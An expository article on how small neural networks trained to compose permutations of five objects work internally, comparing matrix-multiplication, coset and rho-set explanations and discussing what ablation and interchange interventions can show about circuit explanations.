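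| One 5-cycle | 24 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A 3-cycle and a swap | 20 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The sign irrep can't solve the task alone, but it gives −1 to the ten wrong answers that score highest under the standard irrep. Adding the two characters gives the right answer a score of 5 and the best wrong answer a score of 2, so the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 3.

### The logits of the trained network

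The main network of Chughtai and colleagues uses exactly these two irreps. They correlated its logits for all 120³ = 1,728,000 combinations of a, b and c with the character of each irrep, and found correlations of 0.767 for the standard character, 0.509 for the sign character and zero for the rest. Characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations can be added, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The ratio of the correlations implies that the sign character has about two thirds of the weight of the standard one. The right answer still leads the best wrong answer by 3 with these weights.

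Replacing the logits with the best combination of the two characters lowered the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also write that removing the other 15% of the logits did not change the loss. These appear to be the same operation, so it is unclear how much the loss improved, but neither result shows the loss rising without the remaining 15%.

The fit is informative because it needs only two of the group's seven characters, just as the fit for modular addition needed only a few waves. But it is little evidence of how the network computes its output. A network that counted how many objects ab and c send to the same place would produce the standard character without multiplying any matrices.

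The fit was also much worse in three other networks trained on S5, where the characters explained between 39% and 60% of the variance in the logits. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ReLU neurons, which can only approximate a matrix product and add other terms to the logits. They do not regard it as evidence against GCR. But GCR still leaves about half of the variance in these networks' logits unexplained, even if the unexplained part does not affect which answer gets the highest logit.

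### The embeddings

If the network looks up matrices, its weights should contain their entries. Take one entry of the standard irrep's matrix and write down its value for each of the 120 permutations. The result is a list of 120 numbers, and the 16 entries give 16 such lists. The sign irrep adds one more. GCR predicts that each neuron's lists for the left input, the right input and the answer are weighted sums of these 17. The measured shares of the weights were:

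| | Left input | Right input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard irrep | 93.0% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
| Sign irrep | 6.95% | 6.95% | 9.58% |
| Everything else | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.96% |

The input weights have practically all of their size in these directions. Random weights would have about 14% there, because these are 17 of the 120 possible directions.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether these directions matter by controlling them during training. They used the same task and network design, but forced the embeddings to stay within the 16 directions of one faithful irrep at every step. The median number of steps needed for 95% test accuracy fell from 64,050 to 150. Networks restricted to a random subspace could not fit their training pairs, and networks restricted to half of an irrep's directions never generalised. When they removed every faithful irrep and also restricted the unembedding,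 the network got 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right. These results are stronger evidence than the percentages alone because they show that the directions of a single faithful irrep are sufficient and that the network fails without any faithful irrep.

Neither result shows that the network stores matrices, however, because a network that looked up the places of individual objects would have the same percentages in its weights. Each lookup answers a yes-or-no question of the form "does this permutation send object i to place j?", and there are 25 such questions. If you write the answers to each question as a list of ones and zeros and subtract the list's average, the 25 lists span the same 16-dimensional space as the entries of the standard irrep. The alternative that Stander and colleagues proposed a year later, in which neurons test for membership in cosets, includes lookups of this kind.

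### The neurons

The 128 neurons divide cleanly by irrep. Chughtai and colleagues counted 119 that use only the standard irrep and 7 that use only the sign, while the last 2 never activate. They then measured how much of the variance in the activations, taken over all 14,400 input pairs, comes from the entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab):

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
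| 7 sign neurons | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.00% |
| 119 standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

Step 3 needs only ρ(ab), which makes up 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons. Deleting everything else (the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts and the remainder) did not change the loss.

Chughtai and colleagues could recover the standard matrices of ab from weighted sums of the activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. They could not do this for irreps that the network had not learned. They first projected the activations onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(ab), which makes the low error less impressive, because any 16 independent combinations of those entries can be converted back into the entries exactly. The recovery does show that the neurons contain all 16 independent combinations.

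The weights that lead from these matrices to the logits also match the algorithm. When written in terms of the entries of ρ(ab) and ρ(c⁻¹), they are nearly equal at the 16 pairs of entries that the trace multiplies and close to zero elsewhere. This supports step 3 as a description of how the network computes the logits from its neurons, but it doesn't establish how the neurons came to contain ρ(ab).

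### Deletions and replacements

Chughtai and colleagues also changed parts of the network and measured the loss. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.79.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Delete the standard ρ(ab) part of the neurons | 7.55 |
| Delete the sign ρ(ab) part of the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Delete the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| Delete the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
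| Delete both characters from the logits | 7.60 |
| Keep only the 17 predicted directions of the unembedding | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Keep only the rest of the unembedding | 4.80 |
| Replace the neurons with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The two irreps behave as the theory predicts. The standard irrep is faithful, so the network still works when the sign irrep is removed. Its loss does rise a few hundredfold, because the ten candidates that differ from the right answer by one swap then score closer to it. When the standard irrep is removed instead, the network does worse than guessing.

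These results make it hard to argue that the 17 directions are a side effect of some other computation elsewhere in the network. However, deleting the standard ρ(ab) part also deletes every answer to "does ab send object i to place j?", because these answers span the same directions. The deletions would therefore do just as much damage to a network that worked with those answers.

The replacement in the last row supplies the correct matrix product from outside the network to test the rest of the algorithm. It shows that the unembedding can use ρ(ab), and that the network's version is slightly less accurate than the exact one. Because the replacement bypasses the neurons, it can't test whether they multiply matrices.

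### How the neurons multiply

For the sign irrep, the multiplication is simple enough to read from the weights. Write s(a) and s(b) for the signs of the inputs, each 1 or −1. Up to scaling, the seven sign neurons compute four functions:

- ReLU(s(a) + s(b)), which is positive only when both signs are 1
- ReLU(−s(a) − s(b)), which is positive only when both are −1
- ReLU(s(a) − s(b)), which is positive only when s(a) is 1 and s(b) is −1
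- ReLU(−s(a) + s(b)), which is positive only when s(a) is −1 and s(b) is 1

The first two functions add up to 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, and the last two do the opposite. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 2 when the signs agree and −2 when they differ, which is 2s(a)s(b). The formula that Chughtai and colleagues print adds all four, which would always give 2, but the unembedding weights they report do have opposite signs for the two pairs. Three of the functions have two neurons each, and the fourth appears to have one neuron in place of two. Wu and colleagues later found that two neurons are enough if the unembedding has a bias.

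The equal thirds in the table of neurons follow from the same arithmetic. When s(a) and s(b) are each 1 or −1, ReLU(s(a) + s(b)) equals ½(1 + s(a) + s(b) + s(a)s(b)). Apart from the constant, the terms are s(a), s(b) and their product, all with the same coefficient.

Nothing comparable is available for the standard irrep, which accounts for nearly all of the network's computation. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications, each of an entry from one matrix by an entry from the other. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the network takes advantage of most entries in its matrices being 0, 1 or −1. For such numbers, the product xy equals ReLU(x + y − 1) + ReLU(−x − y − 1) − ReLU(x − y − 1) − ReLU(y − x − 1). If x and y are both 1, the first term is 1 and the others are 0. If either number is 0, all four terms are 0.

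The formula shows that ReLU neurons can multiply such entries, but this network probably doesn't use it. Each term subtracts 1 inside the ReLU, which requires a bias, and the network's hidden layer has none. The embeddings could in principle supply a constant instead, but almost all of their weight lies in the standard and sign directions, and neither contains a constant. The formula would also need 256 neurons, four for each of 64 products, and the network has only 119 standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues expect the network to use a more efficient scheme and mention Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies matrices with fewer products. For 4 × 4 matrices, that algorithm still needs 49 products, or 196 neurons at four per product. They offer no evidence from the weights for either scheme.

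Wu and colleagues therefore describe the ReLU computation in GCR as a "black box". This gap matters because matrix multiplication is the step that would distinguish GCR from other methods of finding ab, and Chughtai and colleagues infer it from its inputs and outputs. Steps 1 and 3 are linear, and the evidence for them is compatible with those other methods.

Replacing ReLU with squaring makes the step easy to explain. Let u, v and w be vectors with d numbers each, and let a neuron's pre-activation be x + y, where x = uᵀρ(a)v and y = vᵀρ(b)w. Each term is a weighted sum of the entries of one matrix. If a second neuron has pre-activation x − y, subtracting its output from the first neuron's leaves (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. When v runs through the d coordinate directions, these differences add up to 4uᵀρ(a)ρ(b)w, by the row-by-column rule for multiplying matrices. Since ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), the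 total is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab).

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that networks with squared activations learn weights of this form when trained on the complete operation table with an idealised form of gradient descent. With probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron settles on a single nontrivial irrep, together with its complex conjugate where the two differ. Its two input lists have the form above and share the vector v, and its output list lines up with their product. This gives theoretical support to the clean division of neurons by irrep that Chughtai and colleagues observed. However, the proof relies on the exact algebra of squares, so it doesn't explain how 119 ReLU neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

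## Does the network multiply matrices or test for cosets?

In 2024, Stander and colleagues repeated the S5 experiment with the same network design and also trained networks on S6, the group of all 720 permutations of six objects. They concluded that the networks test for cosets instead of multiplying matrices. In their account, each neuron tests whether ab belongs to a particular coset, and the unembedding turns the results into an answer. Wu and colleagues then showed that both accounts were partly right. In about half of the networks they trained on S5, the neurons do test for cosets, but the weights combine the tests in a way that neither earlier paper had described.

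### A neuron that tests for a coset

The simplest case is the sign of a permutation, where the two accounts agree. The even permutations form a subgroup of S5 whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. Stander and colleagues describe the sign neuron ReLU(s(a) − s(b)) as a test for these cosets. It is active only when a is even and b is odd, which makes the product odd. When it is inactive, the product is still odd in a third of cases, because an odd a and an even b also give 0. Other neurons have to distinguish these cases, and every network had at least two neurons for the sign.

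The signs of a and b always determine the sign of ab. The other subgroups of S5 (apart from the identity alone and the whole group) lack this property, so the cosets of the inputs determine the coset of the product only in some cases. The networks make use of those cases. Take the coset of all permutations that send 5 to 1. (Stander and colleagues write it as σ(1) = 5, because they list which object ends up in each place.) In the product ab, b acts first and sends 5 to some number k. The product therefore sends 5 to 1 exactly when a sends that same k to 1. The example neuron has these values:

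| k | L(a) if a sends k to 1 | R(b) if b sends 5 to k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The two values cancel exactly when both inputs have the same k. In the earlier example, b swaps 1 and 2, while a sends each number to the next and 5 to 1. Since b leaves 5 in place, R(b) is 4, and since a sends 5 to 1, L(a) is −4. The sum is 0, and ab does send 5 to 1.

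In group-theoretic terms, L is constant on the right cosets of the subgroup that fixes 1, and R is constant on the left cosets of the subgroup that fixes 5. These subgroups are conjugate, which here means they differ only in which object they fix. The only coset they share is the set of permutations that send 5 to 1.

Of the 25 combinations of values, 5 sum to zero, 10 give a positive sum and 10 give a negative one. The neuron is therefore active for 40% of input pairs, and ab never sends 5 to 1 for these pairs. When the neuron is inactive, ab sends 5 to 1 in only a third of cases. Stander and colleagues point out that a second neuron with both signs reversed would be active for the 10 negative combinations. The two outputs would then add up to zero only if ab sends 5 to 1.

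There are 25 such cosets, one for each choice of object and place. Suppose that whenever the example neuron is active, the unembedding lowers the logit of every candidate that sends 5 to 1, and that it does the same for the other 24 cosets. This lowers the logit of every wrong answer but never that of the right one. Stander and colleagues report that their networks' unembeddings work almost exactly this way.

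The example neuron also reproduces a measurement from the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed. They had divided the variance of their 119 standard neurons among the entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab). The same calculation for the example neuron gives nearly the same shares:

| | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example neuron, calculated | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |
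| Standard neurons, measured by Chughtai and colleagues | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The shares depend on how the five values are spaced, so the match does not prove that those neurons have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. But the coset neuron accounts for percentages that GCR left unexplained.

### How common coset neurons are

Stander and colleagues noticed the pattern when they plotted the pre-activations of one neuron. The values were nearly constant on each of the six cosets of a subgroup with 20 elements. To look for the pattern elsewhere, they defined the coset concentration of a list f with respect to a subgroup H:

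C_H(f) = (sum, over the cosets of H, of the variance of f within the coset) / (variance of f over the whole group)

The measure is 0 if f is constant on every coset. It is informative only for subgroups with more than one element, since any f is constant on cosets that contain a single permutation. For the neuron in the plot, the measure was 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and below 0.00001 after 130,000.

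S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, few enough to try them all for every neuron. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, more than 99.2% of neurons had a concentration below 1 for at least one subgroup, and the vast majority of these had one below 0.000001. Every network had some neurons that, like the example neuron, correspond to subgroups that fix one object, and many networks used several kinds of subgroup.

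They also deleted the neurons that did not fit the pattern. Removing those with a concentration of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and accuracy fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. A stricter threshold of 0.00001 removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and at least three quarters of the networks still had perfect accuracy. These deletions show that the networks can do without the neurons that lack the pattern, but not how the remaining neurons work together.

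### The interventions, and a control

Stander and colleagues tested the mechanism by changing the networks in ways whose effects the coset account predicts. The left embedding encodes right cosets and the right embedding encodes left cosets, so swapping the two should ruin the network. Reversing the sign of both embeddings should do no harm, because 4 and −4 still cancel, but reversing only one should ruin it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then respond to negative sums as well as positive ones. The coset tests rely on pre-activations that are exactly zero, so noise that raises them should do more damage than noise that lowers them, because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

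All of these predictions held. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group, so its networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The table gives the mean accuracy and loss for both sets of networks:

| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
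|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
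| Add noise with mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Add noise with mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1, standard deviation 1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The networks that add modulo 53 started with a higher loss because Wu and colleagues trained them for less time, but each change had the same kind of effect in both groups. For example, exchanging the embeddings ruins even a network that adds, although a + b equals b + a. The hidden layer has separate weights for each embedding, so after the exchange, each set of weights receives numbers that training had fitted to the other set.

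Wu and colleagues explain why replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss. This had looked like the most specific test, and Stander and colleagues called the lower loss a very strange property that GCR does not predict. Wu and colleagues write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. In their account of S5, the x/2 terms cancel, as they do in the integral for modular addition, so replacing ReLU(x) with |x| doubles the logits. This doubles the right answer's lead, which roughly squares a small loss. Squaring the original loss of 0.0711 gives 0.0051, close to the measured 0.0045. For S5, the square of the original loss is about 4 × 10⁻¹², and the measured loss is lower still.

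The successful predictions are weak evidence for the coset account, because a network that uses a different algorithm responds in the same way. A failed prediction would have been strong evidence against the account. The direct measurement of the neurons' weights is better evidence for coset neurons.

### Why the logits cannot settle the matter

Chughtai and colleagues had argued for GCR partly because their network's logits resembled characters. A network that tests for cosets can produce the same logits. Suppose it gives each candidate c one point for each of the 25 cosets that contains both ab and c. One of these cosets is the set of permutations that send 5 to 1, so c earns a point for it if ab and c both send 5 to 1. The total for c is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place.

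This is also the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which equals the standard character of abc⁻¹ plus one. Adding 1 to every logit changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so analyzing the logits could not distinguish an exact GCR network from an exact coset counter.

The same relation holds for some other subgroups. Stander and colleagues derive a formula that links coset counts to an irrep whenever the permutation matrices for the subgroup's cosets split into just two irreps, one of them trivial. The 20-element subgroup meets this condition because its six cosets give 6 × 6 permutation matrices that split into the trivial irrep and a five-dimensional one.

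### Other objections to matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues also looked for the matrices and for a step that multiplies them, but found these only for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. They did find that the weights concentrate on a few irreps, and they attribute this concentration to the cosets.

Their best argument is that GCR doesn't explain why a neuron's list would be constant on cosets. GCR requires only that the list be a weighted sum of the 16 entries of the standard matrices. Such a sum can take a different value for each of the 120 permutations, while the example neuron's lists have only five values each. The output weights also follow the cosets. Their average correlation was 0.81 between neurons that test for the same coset and about zero between neurons whose subgroups were merely conjugate.

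Another argument is that a group can have far more subgroups than irreps. S5 has 156 subgroups and seven irreps, and the group of permutations of twelve objects has more than ten billion subgroups and 77 irreps. Some neurons in different networks tested for cosets of the same ten-element subgroup but used different five-dimensional irreps. GCR would count these as different circuits, although Stander and colleagues regard their behaviour as identical. This argument shows that the two accounts are not equivalent, but it doesn't show which is right.

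The coset account also has gaps, which Wu and colleagues list. Many choices of L and R cancel exactly when the product lies in the shared coset, but not all of them would work. If the five values in the example were 0.02, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −0.02, they would cancel in the right places, but the neuron would barely respond to anything else. The account requires the output weights to be lower for candidates in the coset than for the rest, but it doesn't specify their sizes. It also omits the trained networks' bias on the logits. To predict what the whole network does, an explanation has to specify how the neurons' weights relate to one another.

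### Five vectors in four dimensions

Wu and colleagues found these relations by looking at which weighted sums of matrix entries each neuron used. They describe the result in terms of ρ-sets, which are finite sets of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ only permute. For permutations of three objects, the corners of an equilateral triangle form a ρ-set, because the rotations and reflections of the two-dimensional irrep move each corner to a corner.

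The standard irrep of S5 acts on the four-dimensional space of vectors whose five entries add up to zero. Subtracting 1/5 from every entry of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives a vector in this space, v₁ = (4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5), and doing the same to (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on gives v₂ to v₅. These five vectors are evenly spaced around the origin, like the corners of a tetrahedron but in one more dimension. If a permutation g sends 1 to 3, its matrix ρ(g) sends v₁ to v₃.

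Such shapes appear directly in trained weights. Wu and colleagues extracted a tetrahedron from a network trained on the permutations of four objects, and an icosahedron from one trained on the even permutations of five.

The circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in the ρ-set, or several neurons that together do the work of one. It also needs a fixed vector h, which all the neurons share. The score of candidate c is

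score(c | a, b) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢᵀρ(c)vⱼ · ReLU(vᵢᵀρ(a)h − hᵀρ(b)vⱼ)

The expression inside the ReLU is the pre-activation of neuron (i, j), and −vᵢᵀρ(c)vⱼ is its output weight for c. Let hₖ = hᵀvₖ, and suppose a sends k to i and b sends j to l. The pre-activation is then hₖ − hₗ. It is zero when k = l, in which case ab sends j to i. The output weight is −4/5 for every candidate c that sends j to i and 1/5 for every other candidate.

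With i = 1, j = 5 and h₁ to h₅ equal to 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, this is the example neuron from Stander and colleagues. The new information is that the other 24 neurons use the same five values and that their output weights have matching sizes.

### How the 25 neurons rank the answers

For given inputs a and b, as i and j run through all 25 combinations, so do k and l. Every input pair therefore produces the same 25 activations, ReLU(hₖ − hₗ), but in different neurons. The neuron with that activation has i = a(k) and j = b⁻¹(l), where a(k) is the number to which a sends k. This means that vᵢ = ρ(a)vₖ and vⱼ = ρ(b⁻¹)vₗ. Substituting both into the output weight gives

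score(c | a, b) = −Σₖ Σₗ vₖᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)vₗ · ReLU(hₖ − hₗ)

The inputs and the candidate now appear only in the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. If the correct answer scores highest for one pair of inputs, it scores highest by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs.

It remains to show that the right answer wins. Write w for a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The factor vₖᵀρ(w)vₗ is 4/5 if w sends l to k, and −1/5 otherwise, so the score is a constant minus

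Σₗ ReLU(h_w(l) − hₗ)

where h_w(l) is the value for the number to which w sends l. For the right answer, w moves nothing and every term is zero. For a wrong answer, w rearranges the five values, so the five differences still add up to zero. If h₁ to h₅ are all different, at least one difference must be positive, and the score is lower.

This calculation also shows why one neuron per coset is enough. Each neuron responds only to positive differences, so Stander and colleagues expected the network to need extra neurons with reversed signs. But the positive and negative differences always have the same total size, so the circuit loses nothing by discarding the negative ones.

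With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the right answer scores 8. In the earlier example, ab sends objects 1 through 5 to places 3, 2, 4, 5 and 1, and one wrong candidate sends them to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1. For this candidate, w swaps 1 and 2, so the differences are −2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 8 − 2 = 6. Another candidate, for which w swaps 1 and 5, scores 8 − 8 = 0. GCR would give both candidates the same score, because each differs from the right answer by one swap.

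The scores are therefore not a multiple of the character, even when the circuit works perfectly. The standard character explains 53% of the variance in these five values, so a ρ-set circuit could produce fits as poor as those in three of the S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues (39% to 60%) without any imprecise multiplication.

Wu and colleagues also replaced the weights of trained networks with the exact values their formula requires. This lowered the loss in every network that fit their account. Their test is more demanding than that of Chughtai and colleagues, who supplied the correct matrix product from outside the network, because the replacement network still has to compute its answer with ReLU neurons.

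### How the two earlier observations fit together

Both earlier papers had correctly described a property of individual neurons. Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron's lists are weighted sums of the entries of a single irrep, which Wu and colleagues call irrep sparsity. Stander and colleagues found coset concentration. Neither property implies the other:

- The standard character is irrep-sparse, since it is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix. But it is largest only at the identity, so it cannot be constant on any coset that contains the identity and another permutation.
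- The values 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the five cosets of the subgroup that fixes 1 are coset-concentrated. But their average is 3, so the list includes a constant part, which belongs to the trivial irrep.

Subtracting 3 from each number in the second list gives the list 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which has both properties. Doubling these numbers gives the example neuron's values for the left input.

Wu and colleagues prove that a list with both properties must have the form uᵀρ(g)v, where v belongs to a ρ-set. They call this a projected ρ-set. Their proof starts with a list that is constant on the cosets of H. Such a list assigns one number to each coset, so it can be written in terms of the permutation matrices that describe how the group moves the cosets. Splitting these matrices into irreps splits the list into one term per irrep. Irrep sparsity leaves only one term, in which the permuted cosets become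 a permuted set of vectors.

For a single list, Wu and colleagues' account adds nothing to the two earlier observations combined. But it does explain why the networks' neurons always used just one irrep, even though the lists for most subgroups could mix several. Stander and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not explain this.

Later theory supports part of this picture. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks with polynomial activations learn the task one irrep at a time when training starts from weights close to zero. He and colleagues' theorem on squared activations also explains irrep sparsity, but it does not explain coset concentration because it does not require the vectors in uᵀρ(g)v to come from a ρ-set.

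### Why some irreps are more popular than others

The ρ-set account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has two four-dimensional irreps, the standard irrep and sign-standard, which has the same matrices multiplied by the sign of the permutation. Across 50 networks, the standard irrep appeared much more often. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to choose arbitrarily between the two because their dimensions are equal, and they also found that sign-standard performs better for the same total size of weights.

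The difference is the size of the smallest ρ-set. In the sign-standard irrep, the matrix of an odd permutation permutes the vectors v₁, …, v₅ and also reverses their direction. A ρ-set that contains v₁ must then also contain −v₁, which makes ten vectors instead of five. With one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, the standard circuit needs 5² = 25 of the network's 128 neurons, and the sign-standard circuit needs 10² = 100.

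| Irrep of S5 | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a complete circuit | How often the 50 networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (dimension 4) | 5 | 25 | Often |
| First five-dimensional | 6 | 36 | Less often |
| Sign-standard (dimension 4) | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Second five-dimensional | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 | Never |

Wu and colleagues list 12 as the size of the smallest ρ-set for the second five-dimensional irrep. But the subgroup they name for it has 12 elements, which gives 120/12 = 10 vectors.

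They report that the order of these sizes matches the order in which networks favour the irreps. The match is clearest at the two ends, where the standard irrep needs the fewest neurons and a complete circuit for the six-dimensional one would not fit into the network. Chughtai and colleagues describe the other three irreps as about equally common, although one needs only 36 neurons and the other two need 100. So the number of neurons is probably not the only factor.

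### Why deletions seemed to confirm matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues had deleted everything in their network's neurons except the ρ(ab) part, and the loss did not rise. They took this to confirm that the rest was a by-product of multiplying matrices. A ρ-set circuit would pass the same test, even though its mechanism depends on the rest of the activation.

For a neuron of this kind, keeping only the ρ(ab) part is equivalent, up to a constant, to averaging its activation over the 120 input pairs that have the same product. If ab sends 5 to 1, the example neuron's activation is always 0, so its average is also 0. Otherwise, its activation can be anything from 0 to 8, but the average is always 2. Deleting the other parts therefore makes the neuron an exact test of whether ab is in the coset of permutations that send 5 to 1. When all 25 neurons are changed in this way, the scores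 become exactly twice the standard character.

The right answer still scores 8. The ten candidates that differ from it by one swap, which scored between 0 and 6 in the intact circuit, now all score 4. The right answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows from 2 to 4, so the loss should fall. The deletion converts the circuit into one that produces the logits of GCR. The experiment shows that the ρ(ab) part is sufficient, but it can't show that the intact network was running GCR.

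GCR was nevertheless close to the right form, because both it and a ρ-set circuit score c by a fixed weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹). GCR sums the diagonal entries with equal weights, while the weights in a ρ-set circuit depend on h.

### Networks that the ρ-set account does not fit

Of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S5, 55 fit their account. In the other 45, either the vector h varied between neurons, or the neurons did not cover all the pairs of vectors in the ρ-set. Either fault undermines the argument for bi-equivariance, which needs the same set of activations for every input. All 100 networks had irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated neurons, so the 45 differed from the 55 only in how their neurons fit together. Wu and colleagues found the exceptions when they tried to derive guaranteed accuracy bounds from their account and failed for about half of the networks.

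Networks in which h varied also tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. Even in these networks, the vectors h all lay in a single plane. Where pairs are missing, Wu and colleagues speculate that the network approximates the full sum with fewer terms, much as networks that add modulo 59 approximate an integral. Missing pairs were more common in other groups. The account fitted 52% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects and 22% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

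The main network of Chughtai and colleagues is probably an exception too. For any h, the standard character can explain at most 57% of the variance in the scores of a single standard circuit. In the main network, it explains 79% of the variance left after removing the sign character's share. This network probably combines circuits with different vectors h, which would average out some of the differences between candidates of the same type and bring the scores closer to the character.

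## What can interventions show about a circuit explanation?

In an intervention, a researcher changes something inside a network and compares the new output with the one the explanation predicts. A wrong prediction counts heavily against the explanation, but a right one supports it only if rival explanations predict something else. The interventions of Stander and colleagues settled little because networks that cannot use the coset algorithm responded in the same way.

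### Deleting the circuit, or everything else

Ablation can test whether a network needs a circuit to perform a task and whether the circuit can perform the task by itself. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, because almost any serious damage makes a network fail, and a circuit that includes the whole network always passes the second test.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) refers to three criteria that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023 for a circuit in a language model. A circuit is faithful if, on its own, it performs like the whole network, complete if it leaves out nothing that contributes, and minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. Faithfulness here is a performance score, so a circuit can score perfectly even if the account of how it works is wrong.

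To delete a component, researchers replace its output with another value, commonly zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input chosen at random (resampling). *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) argues for resampling. The claim under test is usually that a component carries no information the task needs, not that the network could do without it. A component that outputs 7 on every input carries no information, but later layers may still rely on the 7. Setting it to zero could therefore ruin the network's performance, while averaging or resampling would leave the 7 unchanged.

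The choice matters in the S5 dispute too. Take the ρ-set circuit with 25 neurons and the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and suppose someone claims that each neuron contributes only through the product ab. Replacing a neuron's activation with values from other input pairs that have the same product should then do no harm. There are several ways to do this, and they give very different results:

| Replacement | Right answer's lead over the best wrong answer |
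|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| All neurons take their values from one other pair with the same product | 2 |
| Each neuron takes its average over all pairs with the same product | 4 |
| Each neuron takes its value from a separate random pair with the same product | 0 at least 94% of the time |

The last row follows from a calculation. A candidate that differs from the right answer by one swap loses points through only two neurons. For a random pair with the right product, each of these neurons is inactive half the time. When both are inactive, which happens a quarter of the time, the candidate ties with the right answer. There are ten such candidates, each with its own two neurons, so the chance that none of them ties is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%.

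The deletion Chughtai and colleagues used amounts to the averaging in the third row, which makes the claim look true. Resampling each neuron separately would have shown that the claim is false for a circuit of this kind. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* notes a similar problem with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. It cites a 2024 paper by Miller and others to warn that the scores depend on the ablation method, and adds that they also depend on the choice of prompts.

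### Swapping values between two inputs

Ablation can show that a component matters, but not what it represents. An interchange intervention tests whether the component represents a particular variable in the proposed algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but gives the component the value it has on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the same swap for the variable in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm give the same answer for every choice of base and source, the component plays the role of that variable.

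The two-neuron network that adds modulo 2 is small enough to try this by hand. Its pre-activations are a − b and b − a, so one neuron is active when only a is 1 and the other when only b is 1. One possible algorithm answers 1 if at least one of these conditions holds, and another answers 1 if exactly one holds. The two algorithms agree on all four inputs, because the conditions never hold together. Running the network on the base input a = 0 and b = 1, but giving the first neuron its value from the source input a = 1 and b = 0, makes both neurons output 1. The logit for "1" is then 2, against ½ for "0", so the network answers 1. This matches the "at least one" algorithm and rules out the "exactly one" algorithm, which would answer 0.

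Geiger and colleagues developed a theory of such tests called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the algorithm's variables map to parts of the network and every swap has matching effects in both. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give matching outputs. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the group used an early version of the theory in 2020 to explain how transformers judge whether one sentence containing negation follows from another.

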